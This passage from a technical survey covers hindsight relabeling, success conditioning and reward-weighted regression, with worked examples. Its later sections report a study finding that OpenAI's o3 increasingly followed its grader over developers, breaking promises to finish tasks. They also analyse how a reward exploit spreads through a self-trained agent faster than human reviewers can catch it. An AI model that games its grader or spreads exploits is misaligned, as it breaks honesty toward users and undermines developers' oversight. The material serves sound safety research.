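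Their starting point is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The robot attempts the same instruction several times, and training makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and those from worse-than-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail, they all equal the average and the robot learns nothing. Xu and colleagues relabel every group whose average score is below 0.8, so a group of eight qualifies if at least two attempts failed. Lower cutoffs, which relabel fewer groups, worked less well. Relabeling a group takes four steps:

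1. A program picks one failed attempt at random.
2. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, and writes a short instruction for what the robot did. If the robot touched nothing, the model answers "Nothing" and the program discards the attempt.
3. In a separate query, the model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the video is unclear.
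4. The learner trains on this group alongside the original one.

If the command was "put the green container in the bowl" and one attempt put the tape there instead, every attempt in the group gets a score for "put the tape in the bowl", and those that didn't do this count as failures. An imitation method would learn only from the attempt that succeeded.

Relabeling the whole group also limits the inflation from lucky outcomes. Suppose an action achieves some outcome a quarter of the time, and the program relabels a group of eight attempts after one of them achieves it. The other seven still succeed a quarter of the time on average, so the group's expected success rate is (1 + 7 × ¼)/8, or about 34%. If the learner were given only the chosen attempt, the rate would be 100%.

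The robot chose its actions under the old instruction, so the learner has to correct for the new one. The exact correction, from the 2017 work on hindsight policy gradients, takes the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two instructions at each step so far and multiplies these ratios. In these long runs, the product was typically about two trillionths. Xu and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable.

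On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the method matched GRPO's final performance after about a fifth as many attempts. On a task of closing a microwave, where the robot initially never succeeded, GRPO's success rate stayed at zero while the new method's eventually reached 94%. The relabeled attempts included putting a mug inside and pulling the door open, the opposite of the commanded action. After training, the robot no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave, though learning from such attempts could have given it bad habits.

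On a physical robot arm, success at putting the green container in the bowl rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The robot had often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction, and it presumably learned from the new labels which object was which. The comparison used only one training run per method.

The controls are strong evidence that the content of the labels matters. Assigning random scores, rewording the original instruction, and rescoring the attempts against it all brought little improvement. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups and kept everything else the same, success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. In AgentHER, by contrast, random requests still helped, perhaps because the web agents could also learn from 500 correctly labeled successes.

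Xu and colleagues also adapted the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues, which imitates relabeled runs. After 20 training steps, the adapted method succeeded in 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Xu and colleagues' own method. This was one adaptation on one set of tasks, but the result is consistent with Zhang and Stadie's earlier finding that relabeled goals worked better with Q-learning than with imitation.

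False labels remain a problem. In one example that Xu and colleagues present as a hallucination, the vision-language model wrote that the robot had poured a wine bottle's contents into a bowl. The separate scoring query can catch some of these errors. Training produced smaller gains when the researchers removed the list of objects, the option to answer "Nothing" or the score for unclear videos.

### Wrong derivations with exact labels

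For arithmetic puzzles, a program can write and check the new label without a language model. Suppose a model has to combine 3, 5 and 7, using each once, to reach 22, and it produces 3 + 5 × 7. The result is 38, so the program can change the target to 38, which makes the derivation correct. The program should calculate the result itself, because the model may have miscalculated it.

The model can learn by imitating the corrected derivation. Alternatively, a reward-based learner can use only the new puzzle, which the model attempts several times while the program scores each attempt. The failed run then supplies only a problem of suitable difficulty. The puzzle is easier than a random one in that the model has already solved it once, so training mainly on such puzzles could pull the model toward targets it reaches by habit.

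This works because a program can replace the puzzle's target without changing the rest. If a student gets the wrong total for a grocery bill, though, changing the expected total doesn't make the student's reasoning right. The relabeling program would have to write a new story in which the mistaken steps are correct, which would raise the same difficulties as in AgentHER.

### Using the outcome to assign credit

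*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the achieved outcome without creating new examples. When a run of many steps gets a single reward at the end, GRPO gives every action the same credit. To address this, RELACE estimates which actions deserve more credit, using an entirely reward-based method.

After a run ends, a program builds a second prompt for each step, in which the task is to reach the run's final observation. The program then calculates how probable the recorded action is under each prompt, without having the model choose a new action. If the action is more probable under the second prompt, it gets a higher weight. The weights are relative to the run's average and stay between 0.8 and 1.2.

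The program multiplies the discounted return by this weight, then compares the result with those of other actions taken in nearly identical situations. For example, with the discount factor of 0.6, an action two steps before the end of a successful run has a discounted return of 0.36, which the weight can raise to 0.43 or lower to 0.29.

If a run earns a reward of 0, every weighted return is also 0, so RELACE can't turn a failure into a success at something else. It also doesn't help when every run fails, which is the case relabeling was meant to handle. Failed runs can still lower the credit of their actions when other runs from the same situation succeeded.

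A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RELACE completed 96.4% of simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark and 79.4% of shopping tasks in WebShop. GiGPO, a similar method without RELACE's hindsight weights, scored 90.9% and 73.8%. Another method, GraphGPO, came within 0.8 points of RELACE on WebShop, less than the variation between runs. The scores for the rival methods come from earlier papers, and RELACE used a much lower discount factor than GiGPO, so the hindsight weights may not explain all of RELACE's lead over GiGPO.

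A test on WebShop better isolates the effect of the weights. Weighting actions by their probability under the new prompt alone gave 75.8%, and dividing by their probability under the original prompt raised this to 79.4%. The division matters because an action can look likely in hindsight only because the model would have taken it anyway. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that the weights show an action's relevance to the outcome, not whether the action caused it.

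### Making invented instructions resemble real ones

An accurate relabeled instruction can still differ in style or detail from what people write, so an agent may learn to follow the wrong kind of instruction. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* with agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings.

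During training, an expert program supplies the correct action at each step, but the agent sometimes wanders off the route, and the original directions no longer describe what it sees. A vision-language model then writes new directions for the path the agent took, and the agent learns to imitate its own actions given those directions. The new directions describe the whole path and not just its end, so a detour is part of the directions and not an error. This avoids the problem of slow routes.

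Kim and colleagues show the vision-language model one real path with its human-written directions as an example of style. On paths that also had human directions, this raised a standard measure of overlap in wording from 0.20 to 0.32. It also made the trained agents slightly more efficient, raising a score that combines success with the directness of the route from 50.6 to 52.7.

Each relabeled path is also weighted by how well its new directions match the video, as scored by a separate model that compares images with text. On one benchmark, the agent without relabeling reached its destination 57.2% of the time. Relabeling raised this to 58.6% when every path had full weight and to 62.6% when paths were weighted by the match, so most of the gain came from giving less weight to poorly matched directions.

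Even with the example, the new directions matched their videos much less well than human directions matched theirs, with an average score of 0.32 compared with 0.52. On a second benchmark, where directions average about 120 words instead of 32, relabeling raised the success rate by only one point. Kim and colleagues suspect that accurate directions are harder to write for longer paths.

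## 1997 to 2026: what repeated imitation of successes optimizes

Relabeling turns failed runs into training data. Many developers instead discard the failures, train the policy to imitate the successful attempts, and repeat with the new policy. This simpler method is success conditioning, which several of the language-model experiments used for comparison and called filtering. Its criterion of success never changes, so the data contain no attempts made under other commands, and its theoretical guarantees are much stronger than those for outcome-conditioned policies. If learning is exact, a round cannot lower the success rate, and many rounds lead to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. However, the number of rounds can be very large, and real learning is never exact.

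### Weighting actions by their rewards

*Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) studies the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton proposed in 1989. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, and too large a step can make it worse. The relative payoff procedure can change a policy drastically in one round, but Dayan and Hinton proved that the average reward still rises under certain conditions. Their proof treats the procedure as a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical method from 1977 for fitting models with unobserved variables.

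Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, built on this proof. For a single decision with positive rewards, the core of the argument is an inequality that holds for any weights q that add up to 1:

log J(π) ≥ sum over actions of q(a) × log(π(a) × r(a) / q(a)).

J(π) is the average reward of policy π, and r(a) is the reward for action a. Each round has two steps:

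1. **Expectation.** Choose the weights that make the two sides equal for the current policy. These are q(a) = π(a) × r(a) / J(π), the share of the total reward that came from each action.
2. **Maximization.** Keep the weights and change the policy to make the right side as large as possible. The best choice takes each action with probability q(a), so this step is supervised learning on actions weighted by their rewards.

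At the start of each round, the right side equals the old policy's log J, and it can only rise from there. The new policy's log J is at least as high as the right side, so the average reward can't fall, however far the policy moves. Ghosh and colleagues also used a lower bound, but theirs could be far below the agent's true performance, so raising it guaranteed little.

Peters and Schaal called their method reward-weighted regression and used it to control simulated robot arms. A designer specifies how the hand should accelerate, and the program has to find motor commands that produce this motion. Many commands can produce the same motion, so the reward favors those that need little effort. Part of the training data came from relabeling, ten years before hindsight experience replay. The arm moved at random, and the program treated the acceleration the hand reached as the desired one. After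 two hours of movement, an arm with three joints had learned commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven joints followed its paths almost as well after six hours, but its commands were further from the optimum.

Effort is a cost, so these rewards were negative, and the method needs positive weights. Peters and Schaal converted the rewards with an exponential function, believing that a suitable increasing conversion would leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, found a counterexample. One lever always pays 1. Another pays 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages ⅔. If the conversion turns a reward r into 3ʳ, the reliable lever is worth 3 and the gamble averages

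⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 9 = 3⅔,

so the learner comes to prefer the gamble. This is the same error as commanding a lucky return. It requires luck in the rewards, so it probably didn't affect the robot arms, where the reward depended only on the motor command.

Adding a constant to every reward is safe, but it requires knowing how low the rewards can go, and it slows learning. If two actions earn 0.3 and 0.9, each round triples the odds of choosing the better one, but adding 1 to both rewards reduces that factor to about 1.46.

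### Where the rounds end

A guarantee that each round does no harm doesn't establish where the rounds lead. Expectation-maximization can in general get stuck at a solution that no small change would improve, even though a much better one exists. Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression avoids this in tasks with many steps. They assume that rewards are positive, that the first policy gives every action some chance, and that each round is exact. The update in each state is

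new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s),

where V(s) is the average Q-value of the old policy's actions in that state. The odds between two actions therefore change by the ratio of their Q-values in every round. As the Q-values settle, a worse action loses ground by about the same factor each time, and its share shrinks toward zero. In their test, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, starting from random policies in 100 runs, and it converged smoothly to the best policy.

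Real policies are neural networks that can't match the target in every state. Štrupl and colleagues note that the training objective then gives more weight to errors in states the agent visits often and where its return is already high. For a language model, this would mean that a problem it solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time, unless developers limit the number per problem.

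### Training on a model's own correct answers

With rewards of 1 and 0, reward-weighted regression gives every failure a weight of zero and so becomes filtering. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) made this connection explicit for language models in *Beyond Human Data*. They had Google's PaLM 2 models write many solutions to problems from training sets of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. A program kept the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the models on them and repeated the process.

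Training on these filtered solutions improved the models much more than training on human-written ones, and larger models gained more. Improvement slowed sharply after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the models were overfitting to the small number of problems.

In each round, Singh and colleagues trained the original model again instead of continuing with the latest one. In theory, a perfect learner would match the target distribution of correct answers from any starting point. In practice, restarting from the original model worked about as well as continuing on the target task and much better on other tasks.

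Several methods with other names are variants of this loop. Rejection sampling fine-tuning runs the loop once. Reward-ranked fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring answer to each question. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) collects one solution per problem, and when the model can't solve a problem, it is shown the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. In early experiments by Singh and colleagues, this extra step produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

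In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) lists the Llama 3 models among those trained on their own best answers, and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used the same strategy to stabilize reinforcement learning. These methods typically don't estimate values, so it was unclear what optimization problem, if any, they solve.

### What one round achieves

Russo's answer uses two quantities. The first, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much a policy has changed in a given state:

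χ² = sum over actions of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability.

Dividing by the old probability increases the penalty for adopting actions that the old policy rarely took. Raising an action's probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 to the sum, while raising it from 1% to 11% adds 1.

The second quantity, action-influence, measures how much the choice of action affects success:

action-influence = (standard deviation of the Q-values / average Q-value)².

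Both the standard deviation and the average are computed over the actions the old policy takes in that state. Action-influence is zero if all these actions are equally good or if the policy always takes the same one.

Russo proves that in every state the action-influence equals the chi-squared change, and that both equal the relative improvement from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. The table gives these values for two problems, each with a single decision between two arms, where the old policy chooses each arm half the time. The second problem is Russo's example.

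| | Arms that succeed 30% and 90% of the time | Arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Choices of the better arm after one round | 75% | 50.5% |
| Success rate after one round | 0.75 | 0.50005 |
| Relative improvement | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Chi-squared change | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Action-influence | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Share of the gap to the best arm closed | 50% | 1% |

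In the second problem, the two arms appear almost equally often among the successes, so imitating the successes barely changes the policy. With enough data, a learner that compared the arms' success rates could switch to the better arm immediately.

Russo also proves that the new policy exactly maximizes the estimated improvement, subject to a limit on the chi-squared change in policy summed over the states that successful attempts visit. The estimate assumes that the agent will visit each state as often as it did under the old policy. TRPO and PPO also limit the change in policy, but their designers choose the limit. Here it equals the total action-influence, which is determined by the data.

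The proof uses the fact that the relative change in each action's probability equals the action's relative advantage, which is the difference between its Q-value and the average, divided by the average. In the first problem, the arms lie 50% below and 50% above the average, and their probabilities fall and rise by 50%. By a standard inequality, a change proportional to the advantages gives the largest improvement for its size. A change half as large in the same direction would also be optimal under a smaller limit on the size of the change, so the theorem shows that the update's direction is sensible but not that its size is.

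Russo describes the method as conservative because of how it treats rare actions. Suppose the limit on the change is 1 and the old policy takes some action one time in a million. With the chi-squared measure, the new policy can take that action at most about 0.1% of the time. With the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, a more common measure of change, it could take the action almost 10% of the time. But success conditioning doesn't fix the limit at 1. If that rare action is the only one that ever succeeds, the action-influence is about a million, and after a single exact round the policy always takes that action.

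### Why a round cannot lower the success rate

In a single state, imitating successes is just the improvement step, which never lowers the average Q-value. In a task with many steps, an agent that uses the new policy for its first action and the old policy afterward does at least as well as the old policy from any starting state. Using the new policy for the second action too doesn't lower the success rate, and the same holds for each later action until the agent follows the new policy throughout. Russo states the result as a strict increase, but the proof shows only that the success rate doesn't fall. For example, a policy that always takes the same action in each state doesn't change.

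The gains from different steps build on each other. On the strip of five squares, a robot that pushes by coin flip gets the block from square 3 to square 5 in a quarter of its episodes. Russo's estimate of the success rate after one round of imitation is 0.75, but the true rate is 1. The robot improves at both steps, and the estimate doesn't account for how much more often it now reaches square 4.

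The same thing happens whenever the environment is deterministic and a fixed rule decides what counts as success, because an agent that exactly copies the actions in successful attempts will succeed again. So a language model with an automatic checker should, after one round of exact imitation, solve every problem it previously had any chance of solving. Real models improve much less, which shows how far training is from exact. The model learns from a limited number of correct answers and fits them imperfectly, and developers want it to solve new problems, for which it has no correct answers to imitate. The slow progress in the second column of the table requires luck that the policy can't control, or mistakes that training fails to remove.

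Russo's one result about imperfect training is a bound on the difference in success rate between the trained policy and the exact one:

difference ≤ √(M × Δ / 2).

Δ is the trained policy's excess prediction loss, summed over a whole successful attempt. M measures how much the distribution of states under the new policy differs from that in the old successful attempts, and it is 1 for text generation. Even if Δ is only 0.02, the bound allows a difference of 10 percentage points. For the bound to rule out losing a gain of 0.00005, as in the second problem, Δ would have to be below 5 billionths. The guarantee against harm is therefore weak when the expected gain is small.

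The identity could also help forecast a round's benefit. The chi-squared change can be computed from only the two policies and the successful attempts already on record, whereas measuring the improvement directly requires new attempts and new labels. But a network can also change because it overfits, which would raise the measure without any improvement. Russo leaves open how well this forecast works in large-scale training.

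Success conditioning is also closely related to REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. Russo proves that the first training step on the successes goes in the same direction. If the agent gathered new data after every step, the two methods would differ only in step size. In practice, developers take many steps on one batch because collecting new attempts takes a lot of resources, and the later steps move toward the fixed target that the batch defines.

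### How many rounds it takes

Russo left the convergence of repeated rounds open, although the 2021 proof for reward-weighted regression had already answered much of the question. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, pointed out that success conditioning and reward-weighted regression are the same update. They proved, under different assumptions from the 2021 proof, that the success rate converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions the first policy could take. Their proof allows rewards of zero, which the 2021 proof excluded, and first policies that never take some actions. But it requires finitely many states and actions, while the 2021 proof also covers continuous ones.

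In the problem with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02.

| Rounds | Choices of the better arm | Success rate | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5000 | 0% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.50005 | 1% |
| 10 | 55% | 0.5005 | 10% |
| 50 | 73% | 0.5023 | 46% |
| 110 | 90% | 0.5040 | 80% |
| 230 | 99% | 0.5049 | 98% |

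With arms at 0.3 and 0.9, the better arm would have more than 99% of the choices after five rounds. For a single decision, Brun and Sun prove that the success rate is within ε of the best after at most

log((1 − D) / (D × ε)) / log(E)

rounds, where D is the first policy's probability of choosing the best action and E is the ratio between the best and second-best success rates. For the table's last row, where the success rate is within 0.0001 of the best, the formula gives 461 rounds, twice the true number. Because of the logarithm, a small D costs little. Even if the first policy chose the 0.9 arm only once in a million times, exact updates would bring it to 99% in 17 rounds.

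The speed depends on the ratio of the success rates, not their difference. If two arms succeed 1% and 2% of the time, the odds double in each round, and the better arm reaches 99% of the choices in seven rounds. If they succeed 98% and 99% of the time, this takes 453 rounds. The arms in the second pair are easy to tell apart by their failures, since one fails twice as often as the other, but success conditioning discards failures. Progress should therefore slow as a policy becomes reliable.

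For tasks with many steps and a discount factor, Brun and Sun's upper bound on the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows as 1/εᵖ, and the exponent p can be extremely large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the first policy chooses evenly between two actions, and in every state the better action is worth at least half of the highest possible value. Their formula then allows about 10⁹⁹ rounds to come within 0.1 of the best value. Brun and Sun stress that this is a worst-case bound and that typical problems may take far fewer rounds. Štrupl and colleagues had shown that, with finitely many states and actions, the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but they did not show how many rounds pass before this begins.

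Brun and Sun suggest that slow convergence can be an advantage. Value iteration and policy iteration, the standard methods for a fully known problem, converge much faster. But they produce policies that take a single action in each state, so an agent following one gathers no data about the alternatives. Success conditioning keeps every action the first policy took and adds none, so the policy changes gradually.

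With limited data, repeated imitation of successes can lose actions. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts per round, an action with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from about 90% of the batches, and imitation then pushes its probability toward zero. Russo warns that progress could stall if the policy collapses in this way, since nothing in the method forces it to explore. The method also can't improve from a state where the first policy never succeeds, and Brun and Sun's proof removes such states from the problem. A model that never solves a problem gets no examples for it, however many rounds it trains, and relabeling is meant to fill this gap.

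### When success means a high return

Many tasks give a graded return instead of success or failure. Russo shows how to apply the guarantees to these tasks without changing the objective. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a program can label an attempt that earned 0.7 as a success with probability 0.7, so the chance of a success label equals the expected return.

Developers more often set a threshold and count every attempt above it as a success. Cloning the best 10% of attempts does this, and the 2019 version of upside-down reinforcement learning, which stores only its best episodes, does roughly the same. This changes the objective from a high average return to a high chance of exceeding the threshold. Suppose a steady action always earns 0.7, a gamble earns 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, and the old policy chooses each action half the time.

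| Which attempts count as successes | Choices of the steady action after one round | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.55 |
| Each attempt with probability equal to its return | 64% | 0.59 |
| Returns above 0.5 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Returns above 0.9 | 0% | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.5 speeds up improvement because the steady action always passes and the gamble passes only 40% of the time, which exaggerates the difference between them. With a threshold of 0.9, only the gamble can pass, and one round makes the policy worse. The guarantee still holds for the objective that the threshold defines, the chance of earning more than 0.9, which doubles from 20% to 40%.

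Russo gives an exact formula for this tradeoff. In any state, the improvement in the true objective with a threshold, divided by the improvement with faithful labels, is

√(action-influence with the threshold / action-influence with faithful labels) × correlation.

The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success. In the table, the threshold of 0.9 gives much greater action-influence, but the correlation is −1, so the policy moves quickly in the wrong direction. Russo's own example has 100 arms. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 have volatile returns that average 0.5. Moderately high thresholds did much better than faithful labels, but very high ones favored the volatile arms and made the policy worse.

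Repeating the rounds makes a bad threshold more harmful. By Brun and Sun's theorem, the policy converges to the one with the best chance of passing the threshold, even if that lowers the average return. Checking only the final answer poses the same problem, because solutions with faulty reasoning can pass and the policy then learns to imitate that reasoning. An agent trained only by imitation can therefore end up maximizing a flawed measure of success, which matters for whether such training is safer than reward maximization.

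### Why attempts made under other commands matter

These guarantees compare the new policy with the policy that generated the data. When an agent gathers data under several commands, that policy is the mixture of its policies for all of them. The guarantees therefore don't contradict the examples from 2022, in which the same update, imitating relabeled attempts, made an optimal policy worse.

In the example with two goals, the mixture was a coin flip that reached goal A half the time. Its action-influence is (0.1/0.5)², or 0.04, so one round raises the success rate for A from 0.50 to 0.52, which matches Russo's identity. But the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's own policy for A, which succeeded 60% of the time before the averaging step.

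Eysenbach and colleagues make the connection exact by writing reward-weighted regression as an outcome-conditioned method with two commands, "maximize reward" and "minimize reward". Each state is labeled "maximize reward" with a probability equal to its reward, much like Russo's faithful labels. The agent gathers data only under the "maximize reward" command, so there is no averaging across commands, and the method keeps its guarantee.

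Having many commands therefore does not by itself break the guarantee. A language model may train on thousands of questions, but when developers filter its answers, an answer to one question never becomes an example for another. Each question is part of the state and has its own behavior policy. The guarantee fails only when luck affects the outcome and an attempt made under one command becomes an example for a different command, as in relabeling.

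So the choice between filtering and relabeling should depend on how much luck affects the outcome and how often the agent succeeds. If the agent solves a fair share of its problems, filtering gives it enough examples and keeps the guarantee. If it almost never succeeds, filtering leaves it almost nothing to learn from, and relabeling is worth its risks, especially for deterministic tasks such as arithmetic puzzles.

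## 2019 to 2026: the case for commands in place of maximization

A reward rarely captures everything its designers want, so an agent that maximizes it may score well in ways they would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking. An agent that only follows commands might be less likely to do this, because it isn't trained to score as high as possible. This argument is reasonable, but it becomes much weaker once the agent learns from its own attempts.

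### Models that follow their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to look for alternatives to reward maximization. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents the grader, the process that scores it, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Training alone can't reveal this, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what the grader rewards act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

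To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to change what the models believed. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while the leadership of OpenAI prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing the task. The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

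They applied this to two stages of the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Before it read any documents, the late model broke the promise about as often as the copy in the first column, so by default it may have been acting as if completion was what mattered. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly favored the grader over users and developers as training went on, although the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, since working out how to satisfy the grader is rewarded in many environments.

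### Three meanings of "does not maximize reward"

Someone who says that a command-trained agent does not maximize reward could mean any of these claims:

- The training loss contains no reward to maximize.
- The trained policy does what is typical of attempts that achieved the command, even if something else would score higher.
- The whole loop of gathering attempts and retraining does not drift toward a maximum.

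The claim about the loss is true, but it offers little protection. The loss measures only how well the policy predicts recorded actions. An episode that earned 10 points and one that earned 100 count equally, each as an example of its own return, so training favors neither. But the loss doesn't determine which episodes are in the data or which command the agent will get. Filtering has no reward in its loss either, yet its first training step goes in the same direction as a REINFORCE step, which explicitly raises the success rate.

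Tomek Korbak made a related point in a comment on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong that argues for agents of this kind. If a model wrote whole episodes itself, including their imagined results, and trained on all of them, it would not change on average. Suppose it takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise. Training on an example of action 1 pushes p up in proportion to 1/p, and training on an example of action 2 pushes it down in proportion to 1/(1 − p). The examples occur in proportions p and 1 − p, so the average push is

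p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0.

Any improvement must therefore come from how the environment responds and how somebody selects or commands the results. The post's author agreed that the agent needs to act in its real environment. Any pressure toward high reward enters at the same point.

The claim about the policy follows from Bayes' rule when training is perfect. How much safety this gives depends on the command. The claim about the loop is the hardest to defend, and it matters most for an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

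### Staying close to human behavior

The 2022 post starts with an analogy to image generation. If a programmer adjusts an image until a classifier gives it the highest possible score for "cat", the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples like its training data, will draw an ordinary cat if asked for a picture that people would caption "cat". The author argues that an agent that optimizes the world for a score is likely to produce something as strange as the jumble, while people would prefer a normal-looking world that also scores well.

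The equivalent of the generative model is a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of people and commanded to score high. It learns without acting, so it can't break anything while it learns. The recordings also reflect preferences that the score leaves out. If the people never knocked over a vase, the agent has little tendency to knock one over, even if the score ignores vases. The same should apply to exploits that people never use.

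One commenter pointed out that this agent has the usual weakness of behavioral cloning, because its data don't show what to do if it drifts too close to the vase. The author agreed, but thought the agent would probably still behave predictably, because text and image models give ordinary-looking outputs even for nonsense prompts. The author acknowledged that this is weak evidence, and an ordinary-looking arm movement might still break the vase.

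Copying people also limits the agent to roughly what the best of them can do, and it requires people who can demonstrate the task safely. The post's author thinks people could do this for tending a kitchen, but perhaps not for managing a smart power grid. To go beyond human skill, the author turns to the Online Decision Transformer, which keeps learning from its own attempts. The behavior it imitates then changes over time, and the author concedes that broken vases or deception could eventually look both normal and high-scoring. The author calls the safety arguments tentative and presents them as a reason to run experiments.

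### How ambitious the command is

The post describes several ways to ask for a high reward. The most modest is to choose a return that would be good enough and keep commanding it. An agent used this way resembles a satisficer, which aims for an acceptable result instead of the best one.

Another option, which the author favors, is to command returns in a top percentile of those recorded so far. This resembles a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of known behavior. If a quantilizer picks at random from the best 5% of recorded episodes, no kind of episode can become more than 20 times as common as it was. An exploit that occurs once in a million episodes would occur at most once in 50,000. This limit holds however much reward the exploit earns, whereas a maximizer would use the exploit every time.

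The limit applies to whole episodes. Another commenter warned that actions a person might plausibly take one at a time can add up to a long-term plan that no person would follow. If an agent chose from the top 5% of actions separately at each of ten steps, some sequences could become 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) times as likely. Commanding a return for the whole episode should reduce this problem, though the agent's small errors can still accumulate.

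The most aggressive option favors episodes in proportion to the exponential of their reward. Let π₀ be the policy that imitates the data without any command, R the reward of an episode and Z the average of exp(R) under π₀. The new policy π* gives each episode the probability

π*(episode) = π₀(episode) × exp(R) / Z.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* shows that this is also the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from π₀. To see why, substitute the formula for π* into the divergence of any policy π from π*. This gives

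E[R] − KL(π, π₀) = log Z − KL(π, π*),

where E[R] is the expected reward under π. The divergence on the right is never negative, so the left side is largest when π equals π*. Commanding returns in this way is therefore reward maximization with a penalty, even though the loss contains no reward. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would take up half of the agent's behavior if its reward exceeded that of all other episodes by log(10,000), or about 9.2. Kumar and colleagues had derived a rule of the same form in 2019 for raising their commands, so this is close to how at least one of the original methods justified itself.

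### How fast one exploit spreads

The main disagreement in the comments was about how quickly a newly discovered exploit would spread. The author expected it to spread slowly because it would at first be unusual even among high-scoring episodes, so people would have time to notice it and give negative feedback.

A commenter objected that a model of the environment can let an agent change its behavior after a single experience, as a mouse may go straight to a new food location after finding food there once. The author replied with the example of an agent that has stored 10,000 episodes, one of which used an exploit, and aims for the top 5%. A policy that always used the exploit would mispredict 499 of the 500 best episodes, so training would not produce it.

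The commenter still objected that if ordinary returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and one exploit earns 10,000, the model should conclude that its old idea of a high return was wrong and immediately aim for 10,000. The author replied that this misunderstands the algorithm. The policy imitates the stored episodes that earned the commanded return, rather than trying to make that return as likely as possible. A program calculates the command from those episodes, so the network's beliefs about possible returns don't matter.

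The author's reply is right about commands based on percentiles, but not about every way of choosing commands. In the commenter's example, the cutoff for the top 5% is about 125, and one exploit hardly moves it. But the 2019 version of upside-down reinforcement learning uses the average and standard deviation of its 100 best episodes. If 99 of them earned 140 and the exploit earned 10,000, the average is about 239 and the standard deviation about 981, so the next commands lie between 239 and 1,220. No stored episode earned a return in that range, so the agent's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates, which may or may not lead it toward the exploit.

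With percentiles, the spread can be calculated under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that

- the exploit earns more than any other behavior,
- the agent imitates exactly, so it uses the exploit as often as the exploit appears among the best 5% of stored episodes,
- the exploit works every time, and
- each round replaces all 10,000 stored episodes with new ones.

| Full replacements of the data | Exploits among 10,000 episodes | Share of the best 500 |
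|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 4% |
| 2 | 400 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100% |

The author is right that the policy doesn't flip after one discovery, but the exploit takes over after three replacements, or 30,000 episodes. The quantilizer's limit of 20 holds in every round, but it is relative to the latest data, which already contain the previous round's exploits, so after three rounds the limits multiply to 8,000. An exploit that beats other episodes by one point spreads as fast as one that earns 10,000.

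This leaves people little time to intervene. If reviewers read 100 random episodes after each replacement, they have an 18% chance of seeing the exploit in the first batch and a 98% chance in the second, and they also have to recognize it. Deleting only the episodes they read would leave about 396 of the 400 exploits in the second batch, so they would need a way to find the rest.

The author suggests keeping a fixed share of human demonstrations in the data, such as half. If 10,000 human episodes stay in the store alongside the agent's latest 10,000, the exploit still takes over after three replacements, because it outranks every demonstration. Its share of the best 5% rises from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and then 100%. Requiring half of the imitated episodes to be human would limit the exploit to half of the agent's behavior.

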